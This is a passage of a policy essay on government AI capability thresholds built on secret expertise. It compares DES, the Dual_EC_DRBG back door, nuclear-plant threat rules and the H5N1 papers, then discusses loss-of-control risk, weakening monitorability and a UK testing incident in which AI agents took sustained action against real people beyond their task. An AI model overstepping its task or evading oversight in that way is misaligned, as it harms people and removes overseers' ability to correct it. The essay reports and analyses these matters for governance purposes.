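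The panel could be especially useful for models that the NSA had found below the threshold, since their developers have no reason to complain. Once a year, the panel could compare those findings with classified reports of what hackers had since done with the same models. The NSA would have to keep full records of every test for this, including tests that found no danger.

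## What earlier standards based on secret knowledge show

American agencies based standards on secret knowledge long before AI, and in some cases enough has become public to judge those standards. Four cases are well documented: two encryption standards, the security rules for nuclear power plants, and a decision about publishing research on bird flu. In each case, outsiders had to decide whether to trust a judgment they could not fully check.

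### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its computers. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. The NSA had advised IBM, and many suspected the agency was hiding a weakness.

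They were suspicious of DES's substitution tables and its short key. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each using eight tables, called S-boxes, that replace six bits with four. IBM's earlier algorithm, Lucifer, had used different S-boxes, and nobody explained the change. The key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message, was only 56 bits long, compared with 128 in Lucifer.

The S-boxes turned out to strengthen DES. Coppersmith (1994) revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM's team had known about an attack called differential cryptanalysis as early as 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. The attacker compares the encryptions of pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes each message with the secret key, but the key cancels out of the difference between the two, much as adding the same number to two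 others leaves the gap between them unchanged. The attacker can therefore follow the difference from round to round. If an S-box turns some differences into predictable results too often, the attacker can eventually use the pattern to work out the key.

IBM chose S-boxes that keep these patterns unlikely. The best pattern for an attacker has about a 1 in 234 chance of surviving each pair of rounds. It has to survive six pairs, which happens about once in 160 trillion attempts. The attacker would need to choose roughly that many messages and get the target's machine to encrypt them.

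After talking to the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the S-boxes' design secret, because explaining them would have revealed an attack that also worked against many other ciphers. Academic researchers published the attack in 1990, about 16 years after IBM's team knew of it. In 1976, a group at Stanford worked out several of the design rules by studying the S-boxes. They could tell that someone had chosen the values carefully, but not whether the purpose was good.

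Coppersmith helped design the S-boxes and admits he has strong opinions about DES. Readers don't need to trust him to check his main claim, though, since anyone can compare his rules with the published tables.

DES's short key was a real weakness. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, contains individual reports by a panel of experts who reviewed the history of NIST's encryption standards. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, knew of no technical reason for cutting the key from the 64 bits first proposed to 56. He thought the cut might be an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives, since the agency both protects and breaks codes. Steven Lipner of Microsoft noted that a shorter key had made DES easier to build into the chips of the time.

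Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so cutting eight bits from the DES key made the search 256 times easier. The cryptographer Bart Preneel extrapolated backwards from modern requirements and estimated that a 56-bit key would have been adequate until 1977, the year the government adopted DES. NIST had no written record of why the key was cut. The agency withdrew support for DES only in 2004, although trying every key had become practical by the mid-1990s.

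The secret expertise behind DES also had gaps. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less encrypted text than the attack IBM had prepared for. Coppersmith wrote that a stricter version of one design rule would have made DES more resistant to Matsui's attack, but as far as he could remember the team had not used it.

For both DES and the nuclear filter that Anthropic built with the NNSA, a company changed its product with help from experts with secret knowledge and could not explain the details to the public. But IBM's engineers understood why the S-boxes were good, while Anthropic's staff have to take much of the NNSA's list on trust. Outsiders also had the complete DES algorithm and could attack it for decades, whereas the NSA's classified test of AI models gives them nothing to examine.

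### A random number generator with a probable back door

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers. The NSA had proposed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, and supplied two constants for it, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve.

The generator holds a secret number. At each step it multiplies a constant, Q, by that number to produce its output, and multiplies another constant, P, by it to produce the next secret number. Normally nobody can get from the output to the next secret number. But whoever picks the constants can start with Q, choose a private number, and multiply the two to make P. They can then multiply an output by the private number to get the next secret number, and so predict everything the generator produces afterwards.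 The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so they also have to guess those, but there are only about 65,000 possibilities.

Experts noticed the problem before the standard came out. A patent application from January 2005 described how to build such a back door, and how to avoid one. In 2006 researchers also found that the output was slightly biased. Dropping more bits would have fixed the bias. People later realized that it would also have closed the back door, because an attacker would have had too many possibilities to try. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

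In 2007, researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the back door at a leading cryptography conference. In response to a critical magazine column, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone knew the private number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

NIST was in a poor position to argue with the NSA because it had no expert on elliptic curves, the mathematics involved. When its staff asked in 2004 where the constants P and Q came from, they heard that the NSA had said not to talk about it. The NSA told NIST that it had generated the constants in a secure, classified way. The NSA also wanted to protect the investment in devices that already used them. Preneel found the investment argument very weak, because two devices can communicate without using the same random number generator. The standard let companies choose their own constants, but a product still had to include the NSA's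 to pass NIST's validation.

In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had a program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". A few days later, NIST advised against using the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm, and it withdrew its support the following April, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). More than 50 validated products had included the algorithm, though FCW notes that few people used it because experts had long been suspicious of it.

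The panel's members disagreed on how much this proved. Felten considered it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, while Lipner saw no clear sign that the NSA or NIST had deliberately weakened the algorithm. Preneel called NIST negligent but could not tell whether it had been complicit. The panel lacked some documents, partly because the NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST, and nobody from the NSA came to the panel's main meeting.

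NIST told the panel that the agency had asked whether there was a back door, when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one. NIST could have easily avoided the problem by choosing new constants at random in public. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that the agency hire more experts of its own, so that it could judge the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted".

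The case matters for AI partly because CAISI is part of NIST and the NSA sets the threshold for hacking ability. NIST's dependence on the NSA was much like regulatory capture, except that the better-informed party was an intelligence agency instead of a company. A civilian AI regulator that relied on NSA summaries of classified tests would know less about those tests than NIST knew about Dual_EC_DRBG, because NIST at least had the algorithm.

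A back door directly helps an agency that intercepts messages, but it is less obvious what the NSA would gain from setting an AI threshold at the wrong level. The agency does benefit from early access to models.

### The attack that nuclear plants must withstand

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States to be able to defend against a hypothetical attack called the design basis threat. The detailed version specifies the number of attackers, their weapons and the size of their vehicle bomb. The NRC bases it on reports from intelligence agencies and gives the public only a general description. Of the four cases, this is the most like an AI capability threshold, because AI developers also plan for hypothetical attackers and private companies pay for the safeguards in both industries.

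After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the NRC's threat analysts began to revise the design basis threat. They considered, for example, whether terrorists had used a weapon in stable countries or only in war zones, and whether they had used it against well-guarded targets. In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to the nuclear industry, state governments and other federal agencies. The analysts kept studying the intelligence while the comments came in.

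The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the possibility of a violent insider. It said defending against one of the weapons would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first, and up to $2 million a year afterwards. Across all 65 sites, the initial cost would have been roughly $65 million to $455 million.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had access to the secret details, later investigated for the chairman of a House subcommittee. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the analysts reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped some of the weapons it had objected to. They made changes that the industry recommended "even though the intelligence information had not changed".

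The NRC's commissioners then removed two more weapons, although the analysts had good evidence for including both. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The document recording the decision gave no reason for it. One commissioner thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, and plants do not have to defend against such enemies. Another wanted to know first whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against the weapons.

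GAO concluded that the process had created an appearance of industry influence, but not that the industry had captured the NRC. NRC officials said the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defenses were reasonable, and that they had consulted the industry during drafting to save time after the attacks. The industry also lost some arguments. The final version still included an insider, though plants could reduce that risk by screening their staff, and the commissioners accepted the number of attackers that the analysts recommended. By the industry's count, plants spent more than $1.2 billion on security improvements after September 11.

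A comparison with the Energy Department makes the industry's influence look more likely. The department used similar intelligence to write a design basis threat for its own sites with similar radioactive materials, and it included several weapons that the NRC left out.

The case is the best evidence here on whether secret expertise prevents capture, which is usually explained by an agency's dependence on industry for information. The NRC did not depend on the plants for information about terrorists, because it had intelligence they had not collected. It also had the legal power to set the rules. The industry argued mostly about cost and what private guards could reasonably do, subjects on which it was the expert. So an agency can know far more than companies about a hazard and still give way to them over how much protection to require.

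Secrecy probably made this easier. If the draft and the final version had both been public, local residents or journalists could have asked why the bomb had become smaller. The public learned of the change only because Congress's auditors could read the secret documents, and even they could not publish the bomb's size.

Something similar could happen with AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House's testing framework in 2026, and the public could not see whether their comments changed it. There is no evidence that the companies weakened the threshold. Because the framework is voluntary, they have less reason than the nuclear industry to fight over a threshold, but they would have more if Congress made testing mandatory.

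GAO recommended that the NRC have a different office collect the industry's comments, so that the analysts would judge only the threat. It also wanted explicit criteria for what private guards could reasonably defend against. The NRC answered that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners. But GAO reported in a follow-up that the NRC had stopped its analysts from collecting comments on a proposed revision until a later stage of the process.

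GAO also found a good reason to keep some details of a test secret. The NRC tests plants with mock attacks, and the auditors watched three of these inspections. In one, a plant employee made gestures during a safety check that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for. If guards know the plan in advance, the plant will look better defended than it is, just as an AI model will look safer than it is if its developer has trained it on the test.

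### The bird flu papers

In the fall of 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed two unpublished papers on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands had led one of the studies, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had led the other. The board worried that someone could misuse the results and recommended leaving certain details out.

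About three months later it reversed its position. At a closed meeting on March 29 and 30, 2012, the members voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They also voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

The members had received a lot of new information. Both authors had revised their papers and explained them in person, and public health experts had presented unpublished data. Officials from the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center had also given a classified briefing. Keim (2012), the board's acting chair, told the Senate that the briefing covered the risk of misuse and the global political effects.

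NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's and minority's reasons. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone do harm and might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also worried that withholding the information would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be misused in the near term, while most of its benefits would come later.

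The findings mention the classified briefing but not how much it mattered. When the board announced the vote, it said that "the additional information changed the board's risk-benefit calculation", according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The "additional information" could be the revised papers, the health data, the intelligence or all three.

In a letter that soon leaked, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's results, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to bring about the reversal, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that he also thought the security briefing was incomplete and useless but had influenced many members. Amy Patterson of the National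 Institutes of Health, which the board advises, disagreed and said that many members had called the briefing "thorough and helpful", according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Osterholm was the publisher of CIDRAP News, so it is not a neutral source on this.

Both accounts suggest that the briefing affected the members' views. Its contents do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether it should have. The briefing did not settle the question, because the board still split two to one. The written reasons suggest that members mainly disagreed about how dangerous the viruses described in Fouchier's paper were. Other scientists could judge that once they had read the paper.

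Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, saw a more practical reason for the decision. He told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak, and that information that is "not born classified can't be reborn as classified".

The choice, like the decision to release an open-weight AI model, could not be reversed. The board published its votes and the minority's reasons about two weeks after the meeting, but no similar record exists for the NSA's decisions about covered frontier models.

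### How the cases compare

| | What secrecy hid | What outsiders could examine | How more came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | A good reason for the S-boxes | The whole algorithm | A designer's paper, 17 years after adoption |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Probably a back door | The algorithm, but not the origin of P and Q | Leaked documents, after 7 years |
| Design basis threat | Changes that followed industry's objections | A general description | An audit for Congress, after 3 years |
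| H5N1 papers | How much the intelligence mattered | The votes and written reasons | A leaked letter, after 2 weeks, though the briefing stayed secret |

These cases show how secrecy can go wrong, but not how often it does, because they are not a fair sample of secret standards. They are well known because people argued about them and documents became public. A standard that worked without controversy would have attracted less attention.

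The hidden information also came out slowly or by accident. Coppersmith explained the S-boxes only after outside researchers had published the attack, and the NSA did not volunteer what it knew about P and Q. Two or three years without anyone finding a fault in a classified AI threshold will therefore be only weak evidence that the threshold is sound.

To a cryptographer without a clearance, the S-boxes and the constants P and Q looked much the same, because both were unexplained numbers in standards that the NSA had influenced. The agency's reputation was a poor guide, because trusting it would have been right for the S-boxes and wrong for P and Q.

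It would have been more useful to ask whether the secrecy was necessary. IBM could not explain the S-boxes without revealing a powerful attack, but NIST could have replaced P and Q in public without revealing anything. By that standard, secrecy is necessary for the NSA's hacking tasks for AI models, as it was for the S-boxes, but less necessary for the White House's unpublished rules on early access, which are more like P and Q.

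## Risks and countries without government expertise

In the cases of the encryption standards, the nuclear plants and the bird flu papers, at least one agency had secret information relevant to the decision. No agency appears to have such information about some of the risks for which AI developers now set thresholds. Anthropic has thresholds for models that automate AI research or might sabotage human control. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Chatbots may also harm their users' mental health, a risk that developers mostly deal with outside these frameworks.

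An official who wanted to challenge a developer on one of these risks might find help in the records of a secret program, or in a civilian agency or a university. There are very few such records on automated AI research, and civilian agencies and universities have very little expertise in it.

| Risk | Secret programs | Civilian agencies and open science | Do governments know more than developers about the harm? |
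|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Extensive | Little on weapon design | Yes, much more |
| Chemical | Extensive | Extensive | Yes, on production and use |
| Biological | Some | Extensive | On a few questions |
| Cyber | Extensive | Extensive | On secret networks and foreign hackers |
| Automated AI research | None known | A little, mostly nonprofits | No |
| Loss of control | None known | Growing | No |
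| Large-scale manipulation | Some | Extensive | On foreign campaigns |
| Psychological harm | Little | Extensive on mental illness | On illness, but not on chatbot use |

### The four newer risks

In automated AI research, AI systems build better AI systems. The main fear is that progress would become too fast for people to check. The work happens inside AI companies, so almost no one but their staff can watch it closely. An intelligence agency may know how far a foreign developer has got, but no government is known to have its own program that would let it learn what goes wrong. Outsiders can still test published models for the skills involved, as the nonprofit METR does. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

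Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't correct it. The closest that governments come to secret expertise on this risk is probably counterintelligence, since agencies have spent decades looking for disloyal employees with access to important systems. The comparison is loose because testers can put an AI agent in the same situation a thousand times and read some of its reasoning, but can't do either with a spy.

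Governments know more about manipulation because many have practiced it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the story that American scientists had created AIDS, and Western agencies kept files on such campaigns. France's VIGINUM, an agency created in 2021 to detect foreign interference online, publishes many of its findings. But records of a propaganda campaign show much less about whether it changed anyone's mind than about what the propagandists tried. Experiments are a better way to measure persuasion, and governments can run them without classified information.

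Doctors and health services know far more than AI companies about psychosis, addiction and suicide, but they lack data on how people use chatbots. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would have been more than a million people. No health ministry could have produced that figure from its own data. A month earlier, the US Federal Trade Commission had used its legal power to demand information, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they measure harm to children from companion chatbots. For this risk, such a power is probably more useful than a classified archive.

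### The argument over perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure for setting limits on general capability, which would cover automated research and loss of control better than a weapons test does. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

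Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each word that came next. If that probability is always one in four, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were guessing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of one in three would have a perplexity of 3. Real probabilities vary from word to word, so testers use their geometric mean. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

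The measure applies to pretraining, when a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well.

On November 30 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, built on the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not suggest where to set this limit, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

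OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, and METR analyzed them within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

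METR could do that arithmetic without anyone's permission, but it could not repeat the measurements, because the test text came from OpenAI's private code and outsiders have neither that code nor most of the models in their pretrained form. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the forum commenter gw, suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from all the delayed progress at once. If that is right, the fast decline may not last. OpenAI's private records of its training runs would probably settle the matter.

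Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites an example from the exchange in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

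The problem is worse for another pair of models. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, o3 had a loss of about 0.902, while GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored only 137 on the index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index | Under a limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

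The limit of 0.89 is invented, but any limit between the two models' losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to manipulate, because a developer can change the measured loss by changing how it organizes training or formats the test. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Because each company tests on its own code, readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their scores.

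Developers therefore supplied the measure, nearly all the data and the best-documented objection, but outsiders had seen the flaw too. Zvi Mowshowitz had objected on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, four days before Kaplan that perplexity misses at least half the picture. Nearly two years earlier, Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI mostly assumed models would become more capable through larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. But outsiders needed the companies' numbers to show how large the problem was.

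Other measures don't settle how fast AI is improving. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, though the cause is uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the sevenfold one because they are for different companies' models. Two broader indexes, one of them METR's own, show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that this discrepancy arises because models differ in how well they use additional output.

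No government agency seems to have published a measurement during the exchange. Altman described perplexity as a way to further the safety standards that developers had promised in an accord with the White House to establish, so by his account the government had left developers to find a way to measure safety.

A government could solve part of the problem without knowing anything about AI research, because it owns huge amounts of text that no developer has seen. An agency could keep some of this text secret and test how well each company's pretrained model predicts it, running the models on government computers. Scoring the predictions per character would allow fair comparisons between models that split words up differently. The scores would be much harder to manipulate, but they would still leave out reinforcement learning. Companies would also have to hand over their pretrained models,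 which they guard closely.

### How Britain built expertise without secrets

The UK government had no archive on AI going wrong, so it set out to produce the knowledge. UK AISI, which began in 2023 as part of a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, hired people who already understood frontier models. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. A larger budget than CAISI's makes hiring easier, but the institute probably also needed interesting work to attract people who could earn far more at a developer. The main attraction is access, since developers let the institute test models before release and Google DeepMind has signed a research agreement with it.

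In a study of AI manipulation published in *Science* in December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade could make it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A developer setting a threshold for manipulation can read the paper, dispute the method and repeat the experiment, but can't do any of this with the NNSA's tests of Claude.

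The institute also measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On cyber tasks it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Countries that no developer invites to test its models can download an open-weight model to practice on and to get a fair idea of what closed models could do a few months earlier.

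UK AISI has both test results on loss of control and experience of an accident in its own testing. During a cyber evaluation reported in August 2026, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped with this work. By October 1 the institute could resume most of its testing. The episode was embarrassing, but it gave a government direct experience of a kind of failure that developers usually see first.

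*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that allow people to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Most of these results come from testing before release, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI wants its first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor models, and a government body has already published evidence on that question. Of the newer risks, this is the one where a state body is closest to being able to contradict a developer.

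### What the testers still need from developers

The institute's knowledge depends on voluntary access. Developers decide when it gets a model, whether it gets a version without safeguards and how much of the model's reasoning it can read. Unlike an inspector of nuclear plants, the institute can't insist on access. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not seek to "mandate requirements" for developers. It also warns that risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. A tester who arrives a few weeks before release would see little of that, and nothing of how the company uses the model for its own research.

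Another government can also obstruct testing. As written, the American directive against foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered the British testers who had helped attack the models' safeguards before launch.

In the United States, President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, sets up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of "top non-governmental experts", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. The White House says the reserve will help expand the pool of talent. The *Fact Sheet* does not give the reserve's size, any rule on security clearances, or any role for it in testing or safety thresholds.

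Such a reserve could still be useful if it gave the NNSA the language-model specialists with security clearances it probably lacks. It would help less with automated AI research, because the people who know the most about the field work for the developers, have recently worked for them or own their shares, and confidentiality agreements cover the details they know best. An expert who left a company two years ago would also remember methods that are now out of date.

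### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves other countries

Most governments lack nuclear weapons knowledge because they promised not to acquire the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids these five from helping any other state "in any way" to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make them or to seek or receive help in making them. Article IV protects the exchange of information for peaceful uses, such as power plants.

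The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no rule about testing AI and does not define assistance. If the United States told Germany that a model was dangerous, that would hardly help Germany build a bomb, but sending the test questions and correct answers might, even if Germany only wanted to test a chatbot. American law is stricter and allows the government to share weapon design information only with an ally that has already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. In practice this has meant Britain, with which the United States has had an agreement since 1958.

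Even marking someone's answers can reveal a secret. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman reported that American officials had secretly helped the French nuclear program in the 1970s, partly through what they called "negative guidance". French scientists described their work, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the right track. An American agency that marked a model's answers one by one for a foreign regulator would be doing much the same thing.

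A country without nuclear weapons could in theory work out its own answers to check a model's against. But a government that hired physicists to solve the hardest parts of bomb design would alarm its neighbors, and saying the work was for AI safety would probably not reassure them. South Africa is one exception. It built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and a few of the people involved could perhaps still judge a model's answers.

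A government without nuclear weapons is unable to judge nuclear hazards, but it can often judge chemical and biological ones. For example, laboratories in Switzerland, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands analyze suspected chemical weapons for the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, so those countries could write and mark a serious chemical test.

### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has legal power over thresholds but lacks the nuclear knowledge to use it. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and in a serious case the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the EU's code of practice, which requires them to assess four groups of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.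 Anthropic therefore has to assess nuclear risk for the EU, even though its own policy no longer has a nuclear threshold.

Suppose Anthropic told the office that Claude gives no significant help with nuclear weapons because the NNSA had tested it. The office could demand Anthropic's documents, but Anthropic received only high-level results. It could appoint independent experts, but a retired weapons designer would still be bound by their own country's secrecy laws. It could ask France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, to run a test, but France could refuse because the EU treaties let a member withhold information whose disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The NNSA could explain a decision to reject Anthropic's claim, but it could not order a withdrawal. The office would have to accept the NNSA's judgment as Anthropic relayed it, or reject it without being able to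 explain why.

The office is better placed to assess risks involving nuclear material. The Commission's research service has laboratories in Germany and Belgium that analyze nuclear material and support inspections. If the Frontier Model Forum is right that a lack of material is the main obstacle for terrorists, the EU has expertise relevant to that obstacle. It could test whether a model helps someone plan a theft from a civilian site, and the European operators of such sites could provide realistic scenarios without involving any weapons laboratory.

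For other risks, the office invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical work, including work on evaluating the code's four groups of risk. This brings in people who know the models, but the same few organizations advise both developers and governments. Several also depend on developers for early access to models, which gives them some reason to avoid quarrelling with those developers.

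### Signs of state testing in Britain, France and China

Britain could run a nuclear test like the NNSA's, since it has its own weapons laboratory at Aldermaston and access to American design information. There is no public evidence that it has. In February 2025 the government announced that UK AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which runs Porton Down. Classified British knowledge of chemical and biological hazards may therefore already inform UK AISI's tests, though the institute doesn't publish how.

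France brought existing bodies together in January 2025 to form INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI. The office that coordinates French national security policy co-leads the institute, whose members include the national cybersecurity agency. That would make classified work fairly easy to arrange, and the French defense ministry has a classified supercomputer for AI. But France does not appear to have publicly disclosed any classified test of a frontier model for weapons risks.

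China has required state checks before release for years, mainly on political content. Under rules from 2023, companies must file many public chatbots with the internet regulator and assess their safety. The technical guidance lists 31 risks, starting with content against "core socialist values", and asks for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it isn't supposed to answer. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also published tests of models for biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and automated AI research. It is not publicly known whether China's weapons scientists have tested a model, and the lack of public evidence doesn't rule out a secret program.

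### Whether governments steer attention towards what they know

Officials tend to ask about what they understand. If governments mostly understand weapons and hacking, they might push developers to concentrate on those risks and neglect others. China's rules fit this pattern well, since the state had decades of experience with censorship and started by testing chatbots for content it censors.

American policy appears to fit this pattern too, but expertise may not be the reason. The NSA knows about hacking, and the government has set a threshold only for hacking. NIST's pre-release tests also concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical risks. But Mythos had just found thousands of flaws in software that everyone uses, so a government without the NSA would probably have worried about hacking in the summer of 2026 as well. And the government's greatest advantage is in nuclear weapons, for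 which it has set no threshold.

The companies' thresholds don't fit this worry well. Anthropic dropped its nuclear threshold but kept two for risks on which no government has an archive. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but nothing suggests that an official asked it to, and it kept tracking AI self-improvement. Outside the United States, the EU's code gives loss of control and manipulation the same standing as weapons. UK AISI has published some of its best work on these two risks since February 2025, when the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name.

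Government testing could still steer developers less visibly, by taking up their time. A developer may have only a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. If the NSA wants the model for up to 30 days to test its hacking ability, engineers who would have been studying the model's behavior may spend those weeks helping the NSA. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty detecting it.

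The neglect that does exist has more to do with the companies' interests. A developer loses very little by blocking questions about nerve agents. A threshold for automated AI research could require it to slow down the work it most wants to speed up, and no outside body knows enough about that subject to tell the company it is wrong. Lorica wants to track how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. UK AISI can partly measure whether monitoring is improving. To measure AI's share of the work, a government would need regular figures from inside the companies, and it could get them with a law like the one the Federal Trade Commission used for companion chatbots.
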